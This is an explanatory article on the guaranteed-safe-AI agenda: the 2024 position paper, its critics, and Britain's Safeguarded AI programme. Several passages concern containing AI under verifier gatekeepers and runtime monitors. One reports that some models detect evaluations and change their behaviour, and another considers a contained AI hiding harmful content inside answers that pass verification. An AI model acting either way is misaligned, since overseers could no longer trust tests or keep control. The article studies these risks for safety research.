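# The authors of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" and their case for provable safety

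## The 2024 paper: who wrote it, what it argues and how a guarantee is built

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, that the system will do something unacceptable, along with a record that outsiders can check. The probability is calculated from a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, much as an engineer calculates the strength of a bridge from a model of steel and loads. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family, and argued that AI systems in safety-critical uses need such guarantees. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its seventeen authors agree on an architecture but differ over how to build the parts.

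### The authors

David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", led the drafting with Joar Skalse, an Oxford researcher who studies how well reward functions capture what people want. Dalrymple was then setting up the British research programme Safeguarded AI. Six others were core authors. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had already written together about provably safe systems. Sanjit Seshia works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. Christian Szegedy works on autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical or technical text into a language that a proof checker can read.

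The remaining nine were contributors: Alessandro Abate, Joseph Halpern, Clark Barrett, Ding Zhao, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Jeannette Wing, Joshua Tenenbaum, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber. Ammann and Goldhaber also coordinated the project.

The paper grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark discovered how alike their research agendas had become. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with the paper's two coordinators on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber described senior researchers arriving at one framework more or less independently. He and Ammann then ran a series of workshops to find out what the agendas shared. The authors trace the shared design as far back as a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961, and none of them presents it as an invention. Dalrymple also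 credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model", in which separate parts of a system specify a task, solve it and check the solution. The group has kept some cohesion since, with seven of the seventeen authors giving talks at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco in March 2025, which Ammann and Goldhaber helped to organise.

### Why the authors distrust testing

Developers usually build an AI system first and test it afterwards. They run evaluations, which are standard batteries of tests, and they do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Both find real faults, but "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that developers can learn little from a clean result about faults the tests missed.

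"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the example of a self-driving car and takes a million test miles without a failure as grounds for a failure rate of about one in a million miles or better. That is too generous. If the true rate were exactly one failure per million miles, the chance of driving a million miles without a failure would be (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A car with twice that failure rate would still have about a 14% chance. The conventional 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a failure-free test would be only 5% likely, which for a million miles is about three failures per million. Claiming one per million at that standard requires roughly three million miles without a failure.

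The correction strengthens the case made in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because it means more testing is needed than the paper allowed for. Kalra and Paddock had done the calculation correctly for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles support that reliability with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million failure-free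 miles would be enough to bound their rates. The statistical argument is therefore strongest for rare catastrophes, which are the main concern of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

All these calculations assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that a powerful AI system may break this assumption by itself, since a technology that transforms the world creates conditions that no tester sampled. An adversary also breaks it, by searching for inputs that cause failures. Even if a fault appears only once in a billion random prompts, its rarity doesn't protect against someone who is looking for that prompt or who planted a hidden trigger during training.

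A system may also behave well because it is being tested. In 2024 this was mostly a worry about future models. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice for an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Running more of the same tests does not help with this, because how such a model behaves under test is no longer a sample of how it behaves in deployment.

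"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues instead for estimating risk the way civil engineers do. According to Ammann, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas an engineer today can calculate that a given bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing under a given load. That number comes from theory and measurement, not from building a million bridges and counting the collapses. The measurement matters because the theory has to be applied to real conditions. The weakness of testing shows that something more is necessary, but it leaves open whether anyone can model an AI system's surroundings as well as engineers model a bridge's.

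### World model, specification, verifier

A GS AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions may change its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those changes. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves, bounds or estimates how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

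The AI can be anything, including an uninterpretable neural network. The verifier uses a separate, explicit world model that people can inspect, not whatever internal picture of the world the AI may well have. Ammann compared this with older proposals to "box" a dangerous AI by restricting its channels to the outside, for instance by letting it only answer questions. GS AI instead restricts the content of the AI's output. Its three components form a gatekeeper, which lets an output take effect only after verifying it.

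How much of the world the model must describe depends on the AI's task. One of the authors' examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do what the original did and to lack certain classes of security hole, so the model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Their list extends to an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, which needs a model of the climate.

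An appendix gives the formal version. Write Δ for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of".

- A policy π maps the history of observations and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).
- A specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1.
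- A verifier V_ψ computes or estimates that score, and returns a set of values between 0 and 1.

A GS AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩, provided that V_ψ(π, m) lies in a permitted set. The definition doesn't specify that set, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Ammann would have the public debate that threshold just as it debates the specification.

The world model returns a set of distributions, where most models would return one, to account for Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned. An engineer may know a valve's failure rate from long records, but has no such records for what a hospital's staff will do when a new machine gives them odd instructions, so any single probability would be made up. The modeller can instead list a range of behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then check the specification against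 every combination. This spares the modeller from having to predict people accurately, which "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes might take an artificial general intelligence in its own right. However, a wider set makes verification more cautious, so fewer policies pass.

### What a specification can contain

A specification differs from the reward function that a learning system maximises. It can express things that rewards typically cannot, such as rules about the order of events or about what would have happened under different circumstances. A system must also be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising, so the authors exclude unbounded measures of how good the world is. They worry about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it.

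Rules such as "stay in this region" or "keep this distance" are routine in robotics and drone control. But a rule against harmful chatbot advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

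A second appendix sketches a definition of harm that draws on work by Halpern and others on causation. It starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others, so one can change a variable and calculate what would have followed. The authors add a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event then causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome.

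Suppose a dispensing robot gives a patient a drug, and the default is 0.8. The robot did harm if the patient ends at 0.3 and another drug would have meant 0.9, but not if every available drug would have left the patient at 0.3. If the patient ends at 0.85 where 0.95 was possible, the robot did no harm but failed to do its best. That last verdict depends entirely on the default, which is an input to the model. If the default were 0.9, the same act would be harmful. The definition therefore still relies on a value judgement, but makes it explicit enough for critics to find. The authors offer this as a starting point, and call applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

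### The three scales

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how hard it is to build.

World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no world model, and its assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator, so the verifier checks one opaque system against another. The important step is to level 3, where human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, which a machine may have drafted. At level 4 the model is a sound overapproximation of physics. It allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so anything proved safe in the model is safe in reality. Even that would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells, which the laws of physics don't specify. Level 5 also has no world model,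 and it makes no assumptions about the world because the specification must hold in every possible one.

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. At level 3, people write the rule in a formal language, for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Much existing engineering is at this level. Level 4 rules are written in logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of words like "pedestrian", which brings back some of the opacity. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want, in all contexts. Critics doubt that specifications or world models can reach the levels needed for general-purpose AI.

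The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and most of what developers call safety testing falls in the lower half: ad hoc tests, standard tests, then automated tools that search for bad inputs with or without access to the system's internals. From level 6, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, it can stop after a finite time and report how much remains uncovered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is never higher than the figure it reports. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The authors think level 9 is enough where there is a formal proof, because the proof can come with a proof certificate, a record that a trusted program of a few hundred lines can check without relying on whoever produced it.

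The formal definition lets the verifier "estimate" the score, and a footnote allows a verifier that never finishes and only produces better and better estimates. (The footnote's formula has each set of estimates contained in the later ones, which must be a slip, since the sets should shrink as the estimates sharpen.) A system can therefore qualify as guaranteed safe even if its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computation. Yet in the main text the authors ask for level 8, 9 or 10 where the guarantee is to be strong, so a reader who meets the phrase "guaranteed safe" in this literature first needs to know the verifier's level.

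Such verifiers were expensive in 2024 because proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. The authors proposed handing that labour to AI. They would train one system to translate the mathematical and computing literature into formal language and another to prove the results, with each improving the other. They saw little danger in such a prover because it could act only on a library of formal facts.

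### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI controls part of an electricity grid. In the world model, the risk of an overload is between 0.1% and 0.3% each hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours, and the modellers cannot narrow the range. The specification's score is the probability that a deployment finishes without an overload. The permitted set is all scores of at least 0.95, which limits the risk to 5% per deployment.

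For 24 hours, the worst case is about 7.0% (1 − 0.997^24) and the best case is about 2.4%. The verifier returns the range of scores from 0.930 to 0.976. Part of that range lies outside the permitted set, so the controller fails. For 12 hours, the worst case is about 3.5%, the scores run from 0.965 to 0.988, and the controller passes.

If the modellers had chosen a single middle estimate of 0.2% an hour, the calculated risk for the 24-hour deployment would have been 4.7%, and it would have passed. This is why it is useful in practice to return a set rather than a single estimate.

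Two back-to-back 12-hour deployments have the same worst-case risk of overload, 7.0%, as the single 24-hour deployment that the verifier rejected. After a month of back-to-back 12-hour deployments, the risk of at least one overload is between 51% and 89%. Limiting the risk of each deployment therefore does little unless the total risk is limited too.

The calculations so far assume that the world model is correct. To allow for errors, the authors suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model should then meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Even with ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 0.90 after 100 steps and about 0.37 after 1,000.

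On the grid, with one step an hour and the same ε, model error adds about 1.2 percentage points over 12 hours. This raises the worst case to 4.7%, still just inside the limit. Doubling ε would raise it to 5.9%, over the limit. No theorem gives the value of ε, so people have to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. The proof is therefore subject to some of the same uncertainty as the tests it was meant to improve on.

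### Monitoring, benefits and the place of testing

For this reason, the authors add safeguards around the verified system. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows and raises an alarm when the two diverge. Switching the AI off may then be the wrong response, as with a fast-moving car, so a simpler and more trustworthy backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Operators can also approve the AI for only a short period, which is easier to verify, after which it shuts down or falls back to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Ammann said that not every author gives these safeguards the same weight, but she considered them important in practice.

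"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" claims three social benefits for its approach. Regulators and the public could read and dispute the specification and the world model's assumptions, which they cannot do with a network's weights. Rivals could trust each other's systems by checking certificates, as states have relied on verification in nuclear treaties. And the work of ensuring safety would be spread over many systems, because a specification and a verification method could be reused for the next AI, while thorough testing must start again with each model.

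The first claim is the most secure, and holds even if the proofs turn out weak. Rivals need more than a certificate to trust each other, because a certificate covers a particular system and the other side must also know that this system is the one running. Some of the authors want tamper-proof hardware to establish that. Reusing the specification and much of the world model may lower the cost of a guarantee for a new AI, but a proof about the old policy does not carry over.

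Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are inadequate, but they would keep testing. Since nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerously capable, they want to have empirical methods that need few resources ready at any time, and to add stronger guarantees as research allows. They think narrow successes, such as a login that provably admits nobody without the right credentials, would be worth having even if the most ambitious versions of GS AI never work.

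## The dispute with critics, tested on DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines assemble DNA from a sequence that a user types in. Laboratories rely on them for ordinary research, but they could also make the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, used them as a leading example of a technology that mathematical proof might control. In their scheme, a synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, and an AI that designs biological molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

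Dalrymple and colleagues took up the example in 2024 in two versions, one much harder than the other. The easier version is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They list it among the easy early projects that need no complex world model. The harder version is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Critics have mostly attacked the bioengineering agent, and some of the replies defend only the synthesiser.

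Ammann answered the critics at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She named two critiques as the most substantial, an essay Andrew Dickson published in August 2024 on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and gave feedback on the 2024 paper. He said he was speaking only for himself and that he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

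### What a proof about a model is worth

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out internal faults in the landing software. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

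Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do. For example, a model that correctly puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees, without giving the exact value, is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees will stay solid.

The wider the set of possibilities a model allows, the more cautious the verifier becomes. A model that allowed anything at all would be perfectly sound, but the verifier would approve almost nothing. The practical question is whether people can build models that are sound and still narrow enough to be useful. In a comment under Ammann's response, someone who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that they can "risible" and the agenda "vaporware", though he added that he would love to see a demonstration.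 Another commenter thought "vaporware" unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

Ammann's own example of a good abstraction comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the paddle's soft rubber and the ball, which the simulation represented with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified error bound. It is a useful approximation, which Dickson says is what engineers usually have, but nobody has shown it to be sound.

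A proof alone also cannot establish that a model is sound, because soundness depends on what the real system might do, which is a fact about the world. For example, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of moving fluids, occasionally "blow up", meaning that they give a fluid infinite speed at some points. The proof checker Lean certified the proof. The equations remain an excellent model of fluids, but the proof shows that they imply something impossible for any real fluid.

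### Limits on risk, and time to recover

Dickson also wrote that advocates of the approach expect to guarantee "failure rates of 0%" for AI systems in the physical world. Ammann replied that this leaves out everything between certainty and a mere estimate. A proof can show that an event's probability is at most 1%, not only that the event is impossible. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that it attributed Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims to the 2024 paper.

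That complaint is largely right about Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept upper limits on probability and even estimates that only converge on a limit. Dickson's description better fits the 2023 paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that breaking the rules built into a machine would be "provably physically impossible".

For DNA synthesis, however, a limit on risk would have to be extremely low to be useful. If a verifier limited the risk to one in a million per order, and a million orders each carried exactly that risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about one in a hundred million per order. Dickson had a point in saying that an estimate of 1% is much less interesting here than a guarantee that the machine will never make a pathogen.

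Dickson also objects that any guarantees will hold only "over short periods of time". Ammann answers that short periods may be enough if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system stays in a condition from which the backup could rescue it. This is a good answer for a power grid, but it helps much less with DNA, because once a dangerous organism has spread, no controller can return the world to a safe state. A runtime monitor has the same weakness if people falling ill is the first sign that the world model was wrong.

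### Whether anyone must simulate a human body

According to Dickson, the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate both physically, over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state. Scientists at Google had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint about the 2023 proposal, saying it called for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

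Omohundro replied to Dickson's readers that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. For example, a weight on a spring obeys the equation m·d²x/dt² = −kx. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Applying this limit requires an upper bound on the energy, but not the weight's starting position or speed. Ammann argues more generally that exact predictions require complete data about initial conditions, but showing that some quantity stays below a threshold often does not.

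The reply works wherever scientists know of something like energy that limits what a system can do. Virulence has no obvious equivalent, so Ammann proposes a more specific check. She argues that to guarantee a virus will not infect people, one need only check whether any combination of the proteins it encodes and the proteins on the surface of human cells could let it in. If none could, the virus is harmless to humans. This replaces a simulated body with many small problems, and it shows that Dickson demanded far more than a useful guarantee requires.

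The check is still much less than a proof that a sequence is safe. It covers one route to harm, while the 2024 paper's specification also covers toxic substances, which can do harm without any virus. It is sound only if the modelling of each interaction never misses a real danger, and establishing that is a problem in biology. It would also forbid too much. Ammann concedes that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that many useful drugs would trigger an alarm based on binding to human cells.

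To avoid a blanket ban, she suggests stockpiling antibodies against each suspicious protein and refusing synthesis only when no antibody can be found. She also suggests monitoring the environment for these threats. She acknowledges that all this is too hard for current capabilities. For the sequences the machine was allowed to make, safety would then depend on detecting an outbreak and delivering antibodies in time, and a proof about proteins would not cover either.

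### Verifying the machine instead

Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment under Ammann's response. He wrote that a biosafety board might draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesis machine would provably block everything else. He said that he and Tegmark were not proposing an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe.

This proposal is narrower than what Tegmark and Omohundro had written. They had described an AI whose designs must be provably safe for humans, so the critics had not invented the stronger reading. But the narrow version is much better, because the proof only has to show that a machine obeys a list, which involves no biology. The board makes the biological judgement, and it has no proof to rely on either. New sequences would have to wait for the board's approval, a serious drawback for research that depends on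 making them.

Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, has moved in the same direction. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he said that defence against biological attack was harder than defence against cyberattack but not impossible, since protective equipment and filtered air can keep particles away from people. His example of something to verify was a robotic factory that makes only masks, which he contrasted with verifying that a particular genetic code is not a virus. He thus prefers a much narrower task than the one the paper gave its bioengineering agent, and in doing so concedes a good part of what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds said about biology. A verified mask factory would help people survive a pathogen but wouldn't do the verified synthesiser's job of stopping anyone from making one.

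Because both the list and the factory depend on hardware, a certificate cannot show which system is running. Dickson adds that a buyer's machine might contain a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect that the proof does not cover. He expects such proofs to require intensive and continuous physical inspection, which someone using a chatbot over the internet could not carry out.

Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and grants that the hardware must also be safe from tampering. This is easier than predicting disease, since people design the machines and can make them checkable. But a proof about a new synthesiser does not secure the ones already in use, and Omohundro remarked that today's synthesisers let anybody make anything.

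### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds first objected to the idea of verifying the AI itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the problem easier but the conclusions irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees, as does Omohundro for large models. But the objection doesn't apply to the 2024 design, in which the verifier checks the AI's output, not its network.

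Hatfield-Dodds next objected that using a separate world model doesn't remove the problem. "You've just moved it around a bit", he told his audience, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This makes the assumptions easier to dispute, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

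They also argued, more boldly, that if the most worrying AI scenarios are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. Those scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if it could predict the world well.

But the AI's predictive ability may exist only in its network's weights. Copying that network would give the verifier only a black-box simulator, level 1 on the paper's scale, and not a model that experts have audited. In the same section, the paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. A verifier also needs more than a planner does, because it has to be right about every sequence it approves, while someone who wants to cause harm only has to find one plan that works. The argument shows that good prediction is possible, but not that people could obtain a model they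 can read, check and trust across the whole range of cases.

Dalrymple's more recent argument is better on this point. He told The Cognitive Revolution that good scientific theories tend to be simple, so people could understand the assumptions behind a proof even if the proof were incomprehensible. He imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with AI assistance. He said the work so far on tools for building such models was mostly theory.

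Ammann limits the claim further. She thinks the approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She also says that the approach does not solve alignment in general, meaning the problem of giving a powerful AI the right goals, but is a way to contain such a system and still get useful work out of it.

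These concessions make the position more defensible, but they also explain the frustration in the comment that appears to be Hatfield-Dodds's. He wrote that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. He acknowledged that the two claims often came from different people.

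A contained AI could also hide something harmful in an answer that passes verification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could meet this condition. Dalrymple later estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that tasks generating 5 to 12% of GDP could, which is a lot of work but leaves most of what people want from AI outside the guarantee.

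### Faster proofs, and the specifications they need

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs. He thought writing the models and specifications was harder, and that AI would make a decisive difference there only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann disagreed, expecting AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce surprising counterexamples while human experts kept control of the result. She also pointed to quick progress in theorem proving, where success rates on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

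AI's progress since then has removed any doubt that it can prove hard theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. That proof and some of the others came with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

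When the October results came out, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. That is acceptable for guaranteed safe AI, which was always meant to use a small trusted program to check proofs. But people must understand the statement that the program checks. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone could prove it, whereas nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for a DNA sequence to be harmless.

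The evidence on specifications is much less encouraging. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models turn plain descriptions into TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a computer system may behave. Its reference specifications come with settings for a program that searches every state the system can reach and checks whether the required properties hold. The strongest model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it was also given the names that the checking program required. Open models managed at most 1%. Every model wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so many of the failed specifications were well-formed but described the wrong behavior.

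The benchmark appeared in July 2026, before the proofs of October and November, and newer systems may do better. Its scores also depend heavily on grading choices, which a proof checker does not leave open. For one fixed set of answers, changing only the grading choices that earlier benchmarks had left unstated lowered the success rate from 10.0% to 1.7%.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) attributes the difference to the task itself, because a specification has to turn informal intentions into exact logic. A verifier can't confirm that this translation is right. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that methods for deriving specifications from existing code commonly assume the code is correct and count passing verification as success. If the code has a bug, the specification may describe the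 bug. Dalrymple and colleagues planned to train their translation system partly on statements that it had translated and a prover had then proved, if those statements also helped prove other results. Requiring usefulness helps, but a mistranslated statement can also be true and useful.

Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, offers a partial remedy. One AI model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation means the same as the requirement. This should catch many errors, but the last step is an AI's judgement about meaning, so the formal proof depends on an informal check.

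All these studies concern software or mathematics, where Dickson's objection should be weakest. A program can often check whether a specification holds in every state of a small computer system. Biologists would have to test a formal account of how molecules cause disease against experiments, which faster theorem proving does little to speed up.

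## Safeguarded AI: the British programme and its change of course

The British government was paying researchers to try to build good enough world models while critics argued over whether anyone could. The money came through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that began in 2022. ARIA puts a single director in charge of each programme, funds it for years and encourages the director to take risks. Dalrymple ran its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme until spring 2026, and by then he had abandoned much of his own plan.

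### The original plan

In Dalrymple's plan, frontier AI (the most capable current models) would build a system for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A gatekeeper would verify the system before letting it run. ARIA (2024) described the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application. Dalrymple compares frontier AI to uranium, which is unsafe on its own but useful inside an engineered containment vessel.

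Politically, the plan was also meant to persuade governments, through a few working examples, that people could use powerful AI safely and still profit from it. Governments would then agree to require this method, or an equivalent, of everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous. Without such an agreement, a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners choose to install one.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: scaffolding, machine learning and applications. Scaffolding covered the mathematical languages and software used to write world models and specifications and check proof certificates. ARIA funded 22 theory projects in this area, including one under Alessandro Abate, an author of the 2024 paper. It set aside another £14.2 million for the software and its interfaces, and would decide after twelve months whether to continue.

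According to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, the machine-learning area was to use frontier AI to help experts model complicated real-world systems and to train autonomous systems. A single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for this work. ARIA (2025) wanted that organisation to set new standards of governance and security, because the abilities it developed could do harm if managed badly.

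Nine British teams began work on applications in 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). They were to find out what customers needed, collect data and design tests. ARIA expected two to four teams to go on to a much better funded second phase and apply the programme's tools in their own industries.

### How the plan changed

ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the £18 million grant. Around that time, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled that ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and that the chief executive agreed in one call.

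The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools such models would use.

The proofs of October and November 2026 show he was right about theorem proving. There is weaker evidence that AI can do the other half of the job, helping experts build models, because even in software it has often written specifications that describe the wrong behaviour. ARIA also gave up having its own AI developer with strict governance. Its security teams can now use any AI they can get, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a SOTA Letters essay about the programme's latest funding.

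ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems, though it let the nine existing projects run to their planned end. The applications were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a narrow, guarded channel, at much lower risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explained on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. Once anyone can use such a model directly, showing that a guarded version also works does little to reduce the danger.

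At the end of April 2026, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Bengio became scientific director in August 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post. ARIA omitted him from its list of the programme's team in October 2026. This is weak evidence that he has left, because in late November the list also omitted Ammann, even though the same page still announced her appointment.

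In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The programme originally planned to use proofs to keep a powerful AI from harming the world. Under the new plan, AI helps to write verified software that is harder for anyone to attack, including AI systems that nobody controls. A verified firewall does not restrain the attacker and protects only what lies behind it. But its owner benefits from installing it whatever other companies and countries do, so the new plan can achieve something without a treaty.

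### A common language for models

Engineers already have mathematical languages for most of the systems the programme covers. They describe the physics of a power grid with differential equations, random breakdowns with probability models and control software with logic. A proof about the whole grid has to combine all of these. The theory teams are looking for one framework that can express and join them, and handle both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. They rely on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Ammann's most ambitious comparison is between this framework and Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of the SQL database language.

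Joining models properly allows assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each proof relies on a stated assumption about another part of the system. Suppose one proof shows that a battery can power a hospital for six hours if it is fully charged when the mains fail, and another shows that the charger always keeps it full. Together they guarantee six hours of power, and nobody has to analyse the battery's chemistry and the charger's software at once.

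An AI must also supply a proof certificate, which may be hard to find but should be easy to check. Suppose a warehouse starts with seven pallets of a medicine, and each day its stock rises by one pallet with probability 2/3 or falls by one with probability 1/3. The specification limits the chance of ever running out to 1%.

The certificate is the function B = 2^(−s), where s is the number of pallets in stock. Tomorrow's expected value of B is (2/3)(B/2) + (1/3)(2B) = B, so B does not rise on average. It starts at 2^(−7), or 1/128, and reaches 1 if the stock runs out. The chance of ever running out is therefore at most 1/128, or about 0.8%, because a higher chance would push the average of B above its starting value. The checker verifies this algebra without simulating the stock.

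Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, one of the 22 that ARIA funded, studies certificates of this type, known as supermartingales. For a system with many variables, nobody could write down a suitable function by hand, but an AI may be able to train a neural network to serve as one. Checking that network can still take far less computation than finding it.

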